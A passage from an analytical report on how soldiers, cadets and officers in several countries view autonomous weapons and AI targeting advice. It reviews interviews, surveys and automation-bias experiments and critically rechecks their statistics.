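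The testimony conveys how a decision made after a night and most of a day without rest can feel well supported and still be wrong. Setting a weapon's limits the day before would avoid some of that pressure, but commanders might need the latest information to notice such a mistake.

### Who answers for the strike

Ramos told the company commander at once that the decision, and the responsibility, were the platoon leader's. The Dutch interviewees came from a similar culture, and several wanted one identifiable commander to answer for the use of an autonomous weapon, provided the weapon was reliable enough for its behaviour to be foreseeable. Otherwise, they thought many people or companies could be held responsible, including the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander and possibly several companies whose software ran on the same machine. One interviewee was troubled that punishment would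 serve no purpose, since neither a company nor a machine can suffer.

For the same dissertation, Pekarev analysed six focus groups that a market research company ran with 53 Estonian residents in spring 2021. These civilians took a simpler view of responsibility, tending to hold that whoever in the military orders the use of an autonomous weapon is responsible for what follows. They also wanted machines to defend Estonia in place of soldiers, but would rather face enemy soldiers than enemy robots.

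The focus group transcripts show that participants put the responsibility on those who gave the orders and did not hold programmers liable in the same way. Pekarev also used software to measure which words occurred together. "Responsible" correlated most strongly with "programmer", at 0.69, ahead of "order" at 0.63 and "officer" at 0.60. Without the transcripts, these figures could give the false impression that participants blamed programmers most.

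### Trust and training

Dutch interviewees wanted autonomous systems to become as familiar to soldiers as their drills. One expected the commander to be trained on the particular system and know it well, much as Wood recommends. They also wanted soldiers who can program, because an army that leaves the software to a supplier cannot check or change it. Soldiers with this skill are scarce, and one interviewee described a barrier of language and culture between people who understand operations and people who write code.

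The Estonian interviews seem to support the link between experience and trust, since people with hands-on experience were more optimistic about the technology. Practice might have shown them what the machines could do. It might equally be that enthusiasts volunteer for new equipment, or that training in easy conditions made these people overconfident. Interviews at a single point in time cannot separate these explanations. To separate them, researchers would have to question the same officers before and after training and compare their trust with the system's actual performance.

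Ramos's account shows why that comparison matters. Ramos had good reasons to trust the snipers and machine gunners after long training together, but on that ridge the trust led to the wrong decision. Training that builds trust therefore has to include cases where the trusted source is wrong. The Dutch defence ministry has begun to include moral and operational dilemmas in its exercises for soldiers to discuss. Exercises with autonomous weapons could similarly include a target profile that fails at dusk, or a road whose traffic has changed since the last reconnaissance flight.

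Such training takes time that some armies do not have. Estonia relies heavily on reservists, and Pekarev suggests short courses for particular roles that do not require deep technical knowledge. The software updates that concerned the Dutch make this harder, because a reservist who learned to judge a weapon at one exercise may find different software in it at the next.

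## What surveys of soldiers and officers show

A survey can estimate how many people in an army share the doubts about autonomous weapons that a handful of officers voiced in interviews, because researchers put the same questions to hundreds of people and count the answers. An army planning short courses on these weapons would want that estimate. However, survey researchers can't ask people what they meant. The answers also concern imagined situations, so they may be a poor guide to what the same people would do with a real weapon.

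### Australian cadets and four levels of independence

In early 2019, more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy answered what was probably the largest military survey on autonomous weapons at the time. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports the results. The trainees were still preparing for their first command, and nearly all were between 18 and 24. About a quarter were women. Of the respondents, 45% were in the Army, 33% in the Air Force and 22% in the Navy.

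Galliott and Wyatt asked the cadets whether they would deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission", and described robots with four levels of independence.

| Level | What the robot does | Willing or somewhat willing | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing without an operator, who controls every function | About 94% | 3.3% |
| 2 | Performs some preprogrammed functions by itself, under human control | About 87% | 6% |
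| 3 | Makes preprogrammed decisions about using force, in predefined areas | 51.7% | 35.4% (Army cadets only) |
| 4 | Uses force with full autonomy | 13.2% fully willing | 47.4% (pooled from the three services) |

Willingness drops most sharply between the second and third levels, where the robot begins to make decisions about force. At the fourth level, Galliott and Wyatt write, a majority would not deploy, and in their conclusion this becomes "a significant majority". Their own figures contradict them. The unwilling made up 41.9% of the Navy respondents, 48.2% of the Army's and 50% of the Air Force's. Weighting each figure by the size of the service gives:

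0.22 × 41.9 + 0.45 × 48.2 + 0.33 × 50 = 47.4%

No other weighting could produce a majority either, since none of the three figures is above 50%.

The mistake may come from how Galliott and Wyatt count people who were unsure. In a footnote about the third level, they add the 16.4% of Army cadets who were unsure to the 35.4% who were unwilling, and conclude that almost 52% "expressed discomfort". Adding the two groups at the fourth level would probably also give a majority. But unsure cadets have not refused, and may only want to know more about the robot.

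Nearly half were unwilling, which is still a lot for a force that expects these people to lead such teams. But the survey doesn't support the claim that most future Australian officers reject autonomous weapons. It doesn't show that most accept them either, because the rest included people who were only somewhat willing or unsure, as well as those who were fully willing.

The third level may matter more to a commander than the fourth. Galliott and Wyatt equate it with semi-autonomous weapons. But a machine that applies preprogrammed criteria inside a predefined area, and then uses force without anyone's approval, is an autonomous weapon system under the ICRC's definition and the American directive's. The munition over the road works this way. If the cadets pictured something like it, about half of them were willing to deploy with an autonomous weapon when it was described as preprogrammed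 and confined to a set area. The description leaves out whether a person approves each attack, though, so different cadets may have pictured different machines.

Wording seems to have affected answers even about robots fully controlled by a person. Twenty-seven cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with such a robot, although Australian forces already use remotely operated gun turrets. Galliott and Wyatt suspect that the idea of a robot with lethal force puts some people off regardless of how it works. They also cite a 2016 study of the American public by Michael Horowitz, in which opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when respondents were told that the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones.

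### Accuracy, safety and control

The cadets also rated how much each of 13 risks influenced their willingness to deploy. More than 86% called the accuracy of targeting and identification important, and 83% said the same of safety. Loss of human control followed at 75.5%. Accountability was important to 59.4%, and another 29.1% called it somewhat important. Only 53.8% rated the risk of weakening command authority as important, and 45.4% rated the risk of harming a unit's cohesion that way.

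The lower figure for accountability is notable because lawyers and philosophers have spent much of the last decade on responsibility gaps. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that the cadets worried more about a machine going out of control than about who would answer for it, since officers have to think about accountability anyway. Alternatively, trainees who had never signed an order may have found accountability harder to imagine than a robot shooting the wrong person. The questionnaire cannot be used to determine which explanation is right.

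Cadets' ratings of ten possible benefits showed a similar pattern. Between 83% and 89% rated protecting their own forces, allies and civilians as important, compared with 26.5% for lower costs and fewer than 12% for reducing harm to enemy combatants. Galliott and Wyatt treat the last result as a warning sign and recommend more ethics training. Some cadets may merely have thought that weapons exist to harm the enemy, but a commander also has to protect enemies who are wounded or surrendering.

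Most cadets rated every one of the 13 risks as important or somewhat important. Ratings of this kind let respondents call everything important without giving anything up, so the survey cannot show how much accuracy the cadets would trade for more human control. An officer choosing between two weapons might have to make that trade-off.

#### Design features

In a 2021 paper, Galliott and Wyatt turned to how design affects these attitudes. They had asked the cadets about five qualities of a system:

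- how well they could understand how it works
- how easy it is to use
- how they feel about it during use
- how well it serves their purpose
- how well it fits the operational context

Researchers also asked about five kinds of information that a system might provide: who authorised the robot's actions, what it planned to do, how much risk it would take in targeting decisions, whether it had understood a command, and how confident it was in the decisions behind its actions.

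Poor usability and the cadets' feelings about using an autonomous weapon at all were smaller barriers to trusted deployment than unreliable or opaque decision-making and being unable to properly monitor the system. This fits their ratings of risk. Training can make up for an awkward screen but cannot correct a weapon that misidentifies vehicles, and an officer who cannot monitor the weapon will not learn of the error in time. At their age, cadets may also assume they can learn any interface. They could be underrating the problem, since a confusing screen is one thing that stops operators from monitoring well.

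Most of the listed information features could work without a radio link, which makes the list useful for planning. Before launching the munition over the road, a commander could see who had authorised the mission, where the munition would fly and its risk threshold, and could check that it had recorded the two-hour limit correctly. The munition would calculate its confidence about a particular lorry only after launch, when it could no longer send that information back. Meeting the cadets' wish to monitor the systems under their command would therefore mean rejecting this munition, or at least using a different version of it.

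In a later chapter drawing on the cadet survey, *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka interpret the results more favourably, concluding that the cadets were open to working with autonomous systems under the right conditions. That conclusion fits poorly with "a significant majority" refusing, but fairly well with the pooled figure of 47.4%. They also warn that relying on such systems could erode soldiers' moral skills.

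### How confident a machine should be

American soldiers gave more concrete answers to researchers at the US Army's Armaments Center, which develops weapons. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on four questionnaires collected between December 2023 and September 2024, partly online and partly from soldiers who had just finished field exercises. More than 130 people took part, most of them American, and some evidently filled in more than one questionnaire.

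| Questionnaire | Respondents | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 88 | 15 open questions for the engineers who develop them |
| Robots on the battlefield | 140 | Agreement with 10 statements, not necessarily about weapons |
| Machine confidence | 22 | How confident a machine must be before the soldier acts, for a person, a four-legged robot and a vehicle |
| Machine confidence under different orders | 10 | The same under "weapons tight" and "weapons free" |

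"Weapons tight" means that soldiers may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, while "weapons free" lets them fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.

Respondents' opinions on lethal autonomous weapons ranged from never using them to letting the machine identify, target and attack. They were generally more comfortable with machines that detect and watch. They expected autonomous weapons to make a force more lethal and reduce its workload, but did not regard them as teammates. Many of their worries, such as battery life, weather and breakdowns, would apply to any equipment. They also doubted that the machines could adapt to the unexpected. Some thought soldiers would have to stay close and watch the machines more carefully, which would offset some of the labour saved.

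In the open answers, people wanted at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100% for friendly troops and civilians. When Mezzacappa and colleagues asked directly how much confidence a machine would have to report before the soldier acted, the lowest answers were about 60% and the average was between 70% and 80%.

Mezzacappa and colleagues urge caution about these thresholds because so few people answered. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average from 22 people would be uncertain by about 9 points either way, and one from 10 people by about 14. This rough calculation assumes a random sample of soldiers, but the respondents were not randomly selected.

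The question also concerned a soldier who acts on a machine's report, so the answers are evidence about decision-support systems, not about the threshold a commander would set for a weapon that fires by itself. The answers covered several stages of the "kill chain", the steps from detecting a target to striking it. Someone might accept 60% for taking a closer look but want far more before shooting.

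#### Why calibration matters

A machine's stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, which means that it matches how often the machine is right. Suppose a machine has labelled 100 vehicles "military, 80%". If about 80 of them are military, the label is accurate. If only 50 are, a soldier who had decided to act at 75% would act on all 100 and be wrong half the time. More formally, the machine is calibrated if, for every confidence level *c*,

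P(military | stated confidence = *c*) = *c*

The Dutch interviewee who asked what a score of 0.95 means had noticed this problem. A recognition program can produce a number between 0 and 1 for any image, but nobody knows whether the number is a probability until someone has compared it with outcomes. The comparison takes many checked cases, because with only 100 vehicles scored at 80%, the measured share of correct identifications could easily be 8 points too high or too low by chance. A machine calibrated on one road can also be badly wrong on another where fewer of the vehicles are targets.

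Calibration alone is not enough. If 5% of the vehicles on a road are military, a machine that gave every vehicle a 5% chance of being military would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a soldier choose a target. The soldier needs a machine that distinguishes military vehicles from others well and also gives calibrated probabilities.

If the machine were calibrated, a soldier just willing to act at 75% confidence would be accepting one wrong action for every three right ones, and so treating a wrong action as about three times as bad as a right one is good. At 99%, the ratio would be 99 to one. People who demand perfect accuracy for civilians can hardly have meant to accept three to one for opening fire. They probably had less drastic actions in mind, or had not considered what the percentage implied.

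Respondents wanted to know how a system tells friend from foe and how often it had succeeded and failed in similar missions, apparently sensing that a percentage would not be enough. Decision-makers wanted to try the system themselves in varied and difficult conditions. Next, they valued other soldiers' experience, and they also wanted test results from people with no stake in the system. Mezzacappa and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were too hard to read and did not separate semi-autonomous from fully autonomous systems clearly enough. They recommend asking about specific functions of a specific weapon after soldiers have used it or at least watched a demonstration.

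### Lushenko's experiment with war college officers

People who are asked directly whether accuracy and human oversight matter to them will usually say that both do. In a conjoint experiment, they consider both at once by rating imaginary systems as a whole. The researcher describes each system by several attributes and picks the level of each attribute at random. One system might be an extremely precise aircraft that carries out strikes by itself, and the next a less precise ground vehicle that relays messages under manual control.

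To find the effect of precision, the researcher averages the ratings of all systems with maximum precision and subtracts the average for those with moderate precision. Because chance set the other attributes, they should be about the same in both groups, and the difference is due to precision. Statisticians call it the average marginal component effect:

effect of a level = average rating with that level − average rating with the baseline level

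Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and political scientist, ran such an experiment in October 2023 with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, where the American military educates many of its future generals and admirals. He published the full results in January 2026 in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). The experiment produced nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 ratings, according to an earlier article for the Modern War Institute. It used a convenience sample, so the sample does not represent the military as a whole.

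Each officer imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. They read nine versions of the scenario, which varied nine attributes: the platform, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, civilian casualties, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation of the technology, and which other country had adopted it. They rated their trust from one to five, and Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from zero to one.

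| Change in the description | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | In points on the five-point scale | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.24 | < 0.001 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.44 | < 0.001 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 | −0.36 | < 0.001 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.36 | < 0.01 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.28 | < 0.05 |
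| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 | +0.20 | < 0.05 |
| Protection instead of strikes | +0.05 | +0.20 | < 0.10 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the attribute had no effect. Lushenko counts values below 0.10 as statistically significant, while many researchers require a value below 0.05, so the last row is weak evidence.

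Civilian casualties had more than three times as much effect on officers' trust as full autonomy did. Officers also trusted systems less when the systems saved few soldiers, and several said they had compared the number of civilians killed with the number of soldiers saved. Trust did not clearly depend on the platform or on which other country used the technology, even when that country was China or Russia.

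Officers trusted shared control most, at an average of 0.68, and trusted both manual operation and full autonomy less. Full autonomy averaged 0.59, slightly above the neutral midpoint of 0.5, but that average covers every purpose, including relaying messages. The combination of full autonomy and strikes reduced trust by 0.12.

One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems that leave no person to hold accountable. Even at that accuracy, a system would wrongly flag many civilian vehicles on a road with few military ones.

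Officers in Lushenko's experiment wanted some regulation, but the results don't show that they cared much whether it was international or American. Average trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lushenko's emphasis on international oversight therefore goes further than the data support.

#### What the ratings measure

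Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. In the strongest result, officers gave their lowest ratings to systems that killed many civilians. This fits the definition badly, because a system can kill many civilians and still perform exactly as its users expect. The officers may have used the scale to express approval as well as trust, so the experiment is better evidence of which weapons they find acceptable than of which ones they expect to work.

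The descriptions also gave officers the number of civilians who would die and the system's precision, which no commander knows in advance. The experiment shows how officers weigh known outcomes, but it does not test how they predict outcomes, which is the harder part of the decision.

Few of the descriptions resembled an autonomous weapon. The published results include four purposes and three degrees of autonomy. If there were no others, about one description in twelve combined strikes with full autonomy, and those descriptions received roughly 70 of the 800-odd ratings.

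The two publications also frame the experiment differently. The Modern War Institute article presents it as a study of teamwork with machines on the battlefield, while the 2026 paper presents it as a study of AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. The battlefield framing fits better because the officers had read about ground, air and space systems that carry out strikes or gather intelligence. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over between levels of war, but suggests that those who doubt this add explicitly strategic scenarios.

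Lushenko acknowledges that some combinations were unrealistic and that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Officers who saw the same scenario twice gave matching answers 87% of the time. This is good evidence that they were not answering carelessly, but they gave both answers in the same quiet setting.

### American cadets

In November 2023 Lushenko repeated the experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets, who gave more than 4,000 ratings, trusted AI-enabled technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, which misidentify more targets, especially when the systems contributed a great deal to the mission.

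Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow examined trainee officers further in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), which questions the common assumption that young soldiers will simply trust AI. In the 2026 paper, Lushenko cites their study as consistent with the senior officers' views on one point, that people should not hand decisions over entirely to machines.

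The Australian cadets ranked accuracy as their top concern, while the Americans tolerated inaccurate systems, but this may reflect the surveys' methods rather than a national difference. The Australians could call accuracy important without giving up anything, whereas the Americans were shown inaccurate systems that also helped to win. The same person could sincerely rank accuracy first on one questionnaire and accept an inaccurate system on the other. The American result is more worrying for an army because a lieutenant on a real mission will also face a choice between accuracy and success.

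### Approving systems that officers do not trust

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports another experiment at the same two war colleges in the same month, which measured trust separately from support. One of five groups of officers read a baseline scenario. The other four read about technology used for either tactical or strategic decisions, with either human or machine oversight. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five.

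Officers had the least trust in machines that make strategic decisions without human oversight. Trust in these machines was 18.8% lower than in the baseline group, and support was 18.3% lower. When people oversaw the strategic decisions, trust was 10.5% lower than the baseline. Oddly, officers supported tactical decisions under machine oversight more than any of the other three uses, and supported this use significantly more than they trusted it.

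Lushenko calls that use "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head on a human body. Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, use the same image for teams of people commanded by an AI. This result does not apply directly to autonomous weapons, because a machine that directs soldiers is different from a munition that picks its own targets.

Lushenko suggests that officers may support technology they do not trust because they feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare that their services have already adopted as a concept. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) found the same "trust paradox" among the American public and suggest that people feared missing out, expected later versions to be more trustworthy, thought the benefits outweighed the risks, or valued the gain in efficiency. In their study, the gap between support and trust was especially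 clear for police surveillance.

An officer can also sensibly support a weapon without trusting it. A commander who knows that a munition often mistakes lorries for tanks might approve it for use against ships in open water, where there are no lorries. Low trust is a reason for tight limits, which are sometimes enough. Support without trust becomes dangerous if an officer approves the weapon because everyone else has and leaves the limits unchanged. Both officers could answer a questionnaire with a four for support and a two for trust, so their scores would not show the difference between them.

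In the same survey, officers who believed that America had to keep up with other countries' AI tended to trust the technology more, and those with more education trusted it less. This suggests that a commander's trust can be high or low for reasons unconnected with how well a particular weapon performs, which makes that trust harder to calibrate.

### British and Finnish officers

Lushenko's 2026 paper also suggests that its results may hold in other countries, citing *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025). Lushenko wrongly describes this study as showing that senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College weigh similar factors when they consider military AI. The study was about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to raise people's physical or mental performance above normal human levels. Miron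 and colleagues held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel about nine ethical principles for augmentation, including informed consent, privacy and human dignity.

Some of the principles, such as accountability and compliance with international law, would also apply to weapons. But an officer's views on drugs or implants for soldiers are not evidence of how much that officer trusts a machine that selects targets. The British study therefore doesn't support the idea that officers in different countries judge autonomous weapons alike.

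*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Turunen and Keinonen, is more closely related to the subject. Between 2023 and 2025, they collected answers from 134 officers on Finland's general staff course, 69% of those invited. Most respondents had served for ten to fifteen years. Turunen and Keinonen told them to assume that the uses of AI in question were legal and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which removed two likely reasons for hesitation.

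Many of the Finns insisted that a person must remain responsible for lethal force. Some would let an AI give orders to autonomous systems but not to soldiers. They were ready to rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield if the system had passed enough tests, had worked well in practice and operated in a way they could understand. These conditions for using AI as decision support resemble what the American soldiers asked for.

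Turunen and Keinonen asked whether officers should refrain from cyber operations whose precise consequences they do not know. Several respondents replied that nobody knows the precise consequences of artillery fire either, and that the usual target identification, damage estimates and risk assessment are sufficient. Some would accept more uncertainty when defending the country's existence than when attacking. The comparison with artillery works less well for autonomous weapons. A gunner who misses usually hits something near the chosen target, whereas a munition that misidentifies a vehicle may strike several kilometres from any target the commander intended.

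Finnish opinion also shifted during the survey. By autumn 2025, most respondents opposed restricting AI to routine data collection, often because an enemy would not accept the same restriction. The Australian answers date from 2019 and the war college answers from 2023, so today's officers may well answer differently.

### From answers to conduct

None of these surveys involved observing anyone using a weapon. The Australian cadets who said they were unwilling to deploy with a fully autonomous robot might go anyway, because officers seldom get to choose their equipment. Galliott and Wyatt predict that if a lieutenant distrusts a machine, the platoon will distrust it too, and will use it as little as possible or leave it behind, regardless of doctrine. This prediction is plausible, but counting how often units leave such machines behind would test it better than another questionnaire.

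Officers may also be less cautious in practice than their survey answers suggest. An officer who says in a classroom that a person must always check the target may stop checking after forty correct recommendations in a row. Respondents may also give the answer they think a responsible officer should give. Lushenko's random descriptions reduce that temptation, because no single answer shows which attribute the respondent cared about, but they cannot recreate the experience of receiving many correct recommendations in a row.

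Danger may also change preferences. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed American personnel who coordinate air support for ground troops, and found that they preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones when troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings. The respondents were describing what they would want in a firefight, but they were not in one when they answered.

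Researchers can narrow the gap by recording what people choose, as they did in an experiment in which West Point cadets identified aircraft. They could put the soldiers who wanted 70–80% confidence in a simulator with a calibrated display, a queue of vehicles and too little time. If the soldiers began to fire at 60%, an army would know not to base its rules on their survey answers. Commanders could set the area, time limit and target profile for a munition over a simulated road, and researchers could then compare the number of civilian vehicles it hit with the number the commanders had said they would accept.

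## What experiments on machine targeting advice show

Questionnaires record what people expect to do with a machine's advice. In an experiment, researchers can deliberately give participants wrong advice and count how many follow it. Since 2022, several teams have run such experiments, or similar ones, with members of the public, students, cadets and Israeli military personnel.

All of these experiments concern decision-support systems. No participant activates an autonomous weapon that then chooses its own targets. The results are therefore evidence about an operator who checks the targets a munition flags before it strikes, and not about a commander who launches a munition that nobody can recall.

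### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), had about 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries identify military aircraft. The samples, collected in 2022, were representative of all adults in seven countries but only of city dwellers in China and Russia. Horowitz is the official who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09.

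Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with parts of the aircraft hidden and ten or seven seconds for each identification. After their first answer, they usually received a recommendation and could keep or change the answer.

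The experiment randomly varied whether each recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was right. This made eight kinds of advice. In a ninth condition, the participant received no advice and could not change the answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and right about half the time, so it contradicted about half of all first answers, regardless of the participant's skill. Participants therefore switched in at most about 46% of disagreements, and in fewer if they sometimes changed an answer that the advice supported. When advisers were described as extensively tested, participants changed their answers more often for human analysts than for the AI, but the reverse was true when advisers were described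 as still in training.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how a person's background in AI affects these decisions. They gave each participant a score from 0 to 1 for knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. In their statistical model, people with the lowest score had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% at middle scores and fell to 16% at the highest. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

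The last part of that curve is weaker than it looks. If *k* is the score, the model adds this amount to the log-odds of changing an answer:

1.289*k* − 1.547*k*²

The expression peaks at *k* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, and the chance falls to 16% only at a score of 1. Nobody scored above about 0.9. At the highest score in the summary statistics, 0.86, the model gives about 19%, almost the same as for complete novices. About three quarters of participants scored below 0.31, on the rising part of the curve. The plain averages peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.22. The data show a rise and a fall, but they do not locate the peak precisely or show that experts rely on AI less than novices do.

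The curve also doesn't measure automation bias directly. Horowitz and Kahn counted every changed answer, so a participant who corrected a mistake on good advice counted the same as one who abandoned a right answer on bad advice. A further analysis, limited to people with poor practice scores, separates the two. About half of the changes were improvements among those who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70% among those who knew most. This suggests that knowing about AI may help people choose when to follow its advice, even if it hardly alters how often they do.

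### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course and offered them a tiny amount of course credit to take part. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

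The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the young members of the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. The cadets also had a stronger background in AI and more doubts about it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, whereas the public tended to agree.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. They counted a case each time a participant changed their answer to follow wrong advice from the AI. The table gives their counts, along with shares that assume half the advice was wrong.

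| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with wrong advice (about half) | 258 | 796 |
| Changed to follow wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Estimate from the statistical model | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
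| As a share of trials with right advice | 89% | 90% |

Kahn and colleagues report two pairs of error rates for largely the same mistakes, 3.9% against 9.0% and 8.3% against 18.2%. The lower rates are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice, where nobody could make this mistake. The higher rates come from a model restricted to trials with wrong advice, so they are the better guide to what happens when a machine errs. That model used 870 trials rather than the expected 1,054, probably because it left out people who had skipped some background questions.

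Even the smaller denominator is too large, because wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. Kahn and colleagues do not say how many first answers were right, but the gap is wide enough that the finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public still looks sound. The cadets' error rate would reach even 18% only if their first answers were right for fewer than half of the easier aircraft.

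Why they did so is less clear, though skill must be part of it. When advice that is right half the time contradicts someone who is right 52% of the time, keeping the answer is right in 52% of cases and changing it in 48%, so changing lowers accuracy only slightly. A cadet who is right 77% of the time and changes the answer will be right in only 23% of cases. A gap remains in the model after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

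Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot definitively prove that training caused the difference between the groups, although Defense One (2026) reported the result as reassuring news that cadets "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical" of AI. The study did not assign cadets to training at random. In its model, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against AI education as the explanation. The groups also differed in nationality and test date, and chatbots came into wide use between 2022 and 2025.

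### The figures for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. Their numbers do not support their conclusion that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice, or their conclusion that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to follow good advice.

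They write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which gives:

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

That is very close to the 516 trials they counted. Keeping only the contradictions would have left about 260, so the 516 seem to be all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet.

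The advice was correct in about 258 of those rounds, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of them as aversion. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets must have misidentified at least 89% of the aircraft at first, in rounds designed to be easy, after getting 77% right in practice. The public must have been wrong about 90% of the time, far worse than guessing. The 229 must therefore include many rounds in which cadets were right at first and kept their answer after the AI agreed with it, which is not a rejection of the advice.

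Kahn and colleagues describe the trials as AI advice. Selecting contradicting advice from the AI and the human analysts together would also give about 524 trials, but the cadets' first answers could then have been right no more than 56% of the time.

The real rate of rejection depends on how many first answers were wrong. If the cadets were right at first in 77% of these rounds, as they were during practice, they rejected roughly half of the correct advice that contradicted them. If they were right in 85%, they rejected about a quarter. Both estimates assume an even split between right and wrong advice, and even a slightly uneven split would change them a lot. The appendix does not break the results down by first answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that keeping an answer is only a proxy for aversion, since a participant may simply be confident. As published, the figures can't show that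 aversion is more common than automation bias, or that cadets and the public are equally prone to it.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, reports the most realistic of these experiments, two studies with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that an armed force uses for targeting, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the method as an experimental survey with simulated decisions.

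*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a research team's finding that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, contrary to the common claim that people approve the output of systems such as Lavender, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza, without scrutinising it.

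Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the difference. This matters because a study with about 2,000 participants can detect a gap of a few percentage points, which is too small to change how a headquarters works. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Comparing machine advice with advice from human intelligence officers shows which source people prefer, but not whether they rely on either too much. Suppose 60 of 100 proposed strikes are lawful, and participants approve 90 when a human officer recommends them and 80 when a machine does. They trust the machine less than the officer, but they still approve at least 20 unlawful strikes on its advice. To measure automation bias as over-reliance, researchers need to include recommendations they know are wrong and record how many participants reject them.

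The abstract reports that "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate the machine's recommendations more thoughtfully. That is good news if they used the added detail to tell sound recommendations from unsound ones. But an explanation can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive, as Wood and Puscas both fear. Equal approval of humans and machines could result either way, so the effect of the added detail is also uncertain.

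Greater caution about each recommendation need not mean fewer strikes. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds a hundred legitimate targets a year and an AI system finds fifty a day. If officers approved 90% of the targets from the human-led process and only half of those from the AI system, the yearly total would still rise from 90 strikes to more than 9,000. Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany argue that finding targets this quickly could remove a practical restraint on war, because armies have never been able to attack everything the law allows. Their argument is theoretical, and the experiments did not test it.

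### Labels on a live picture

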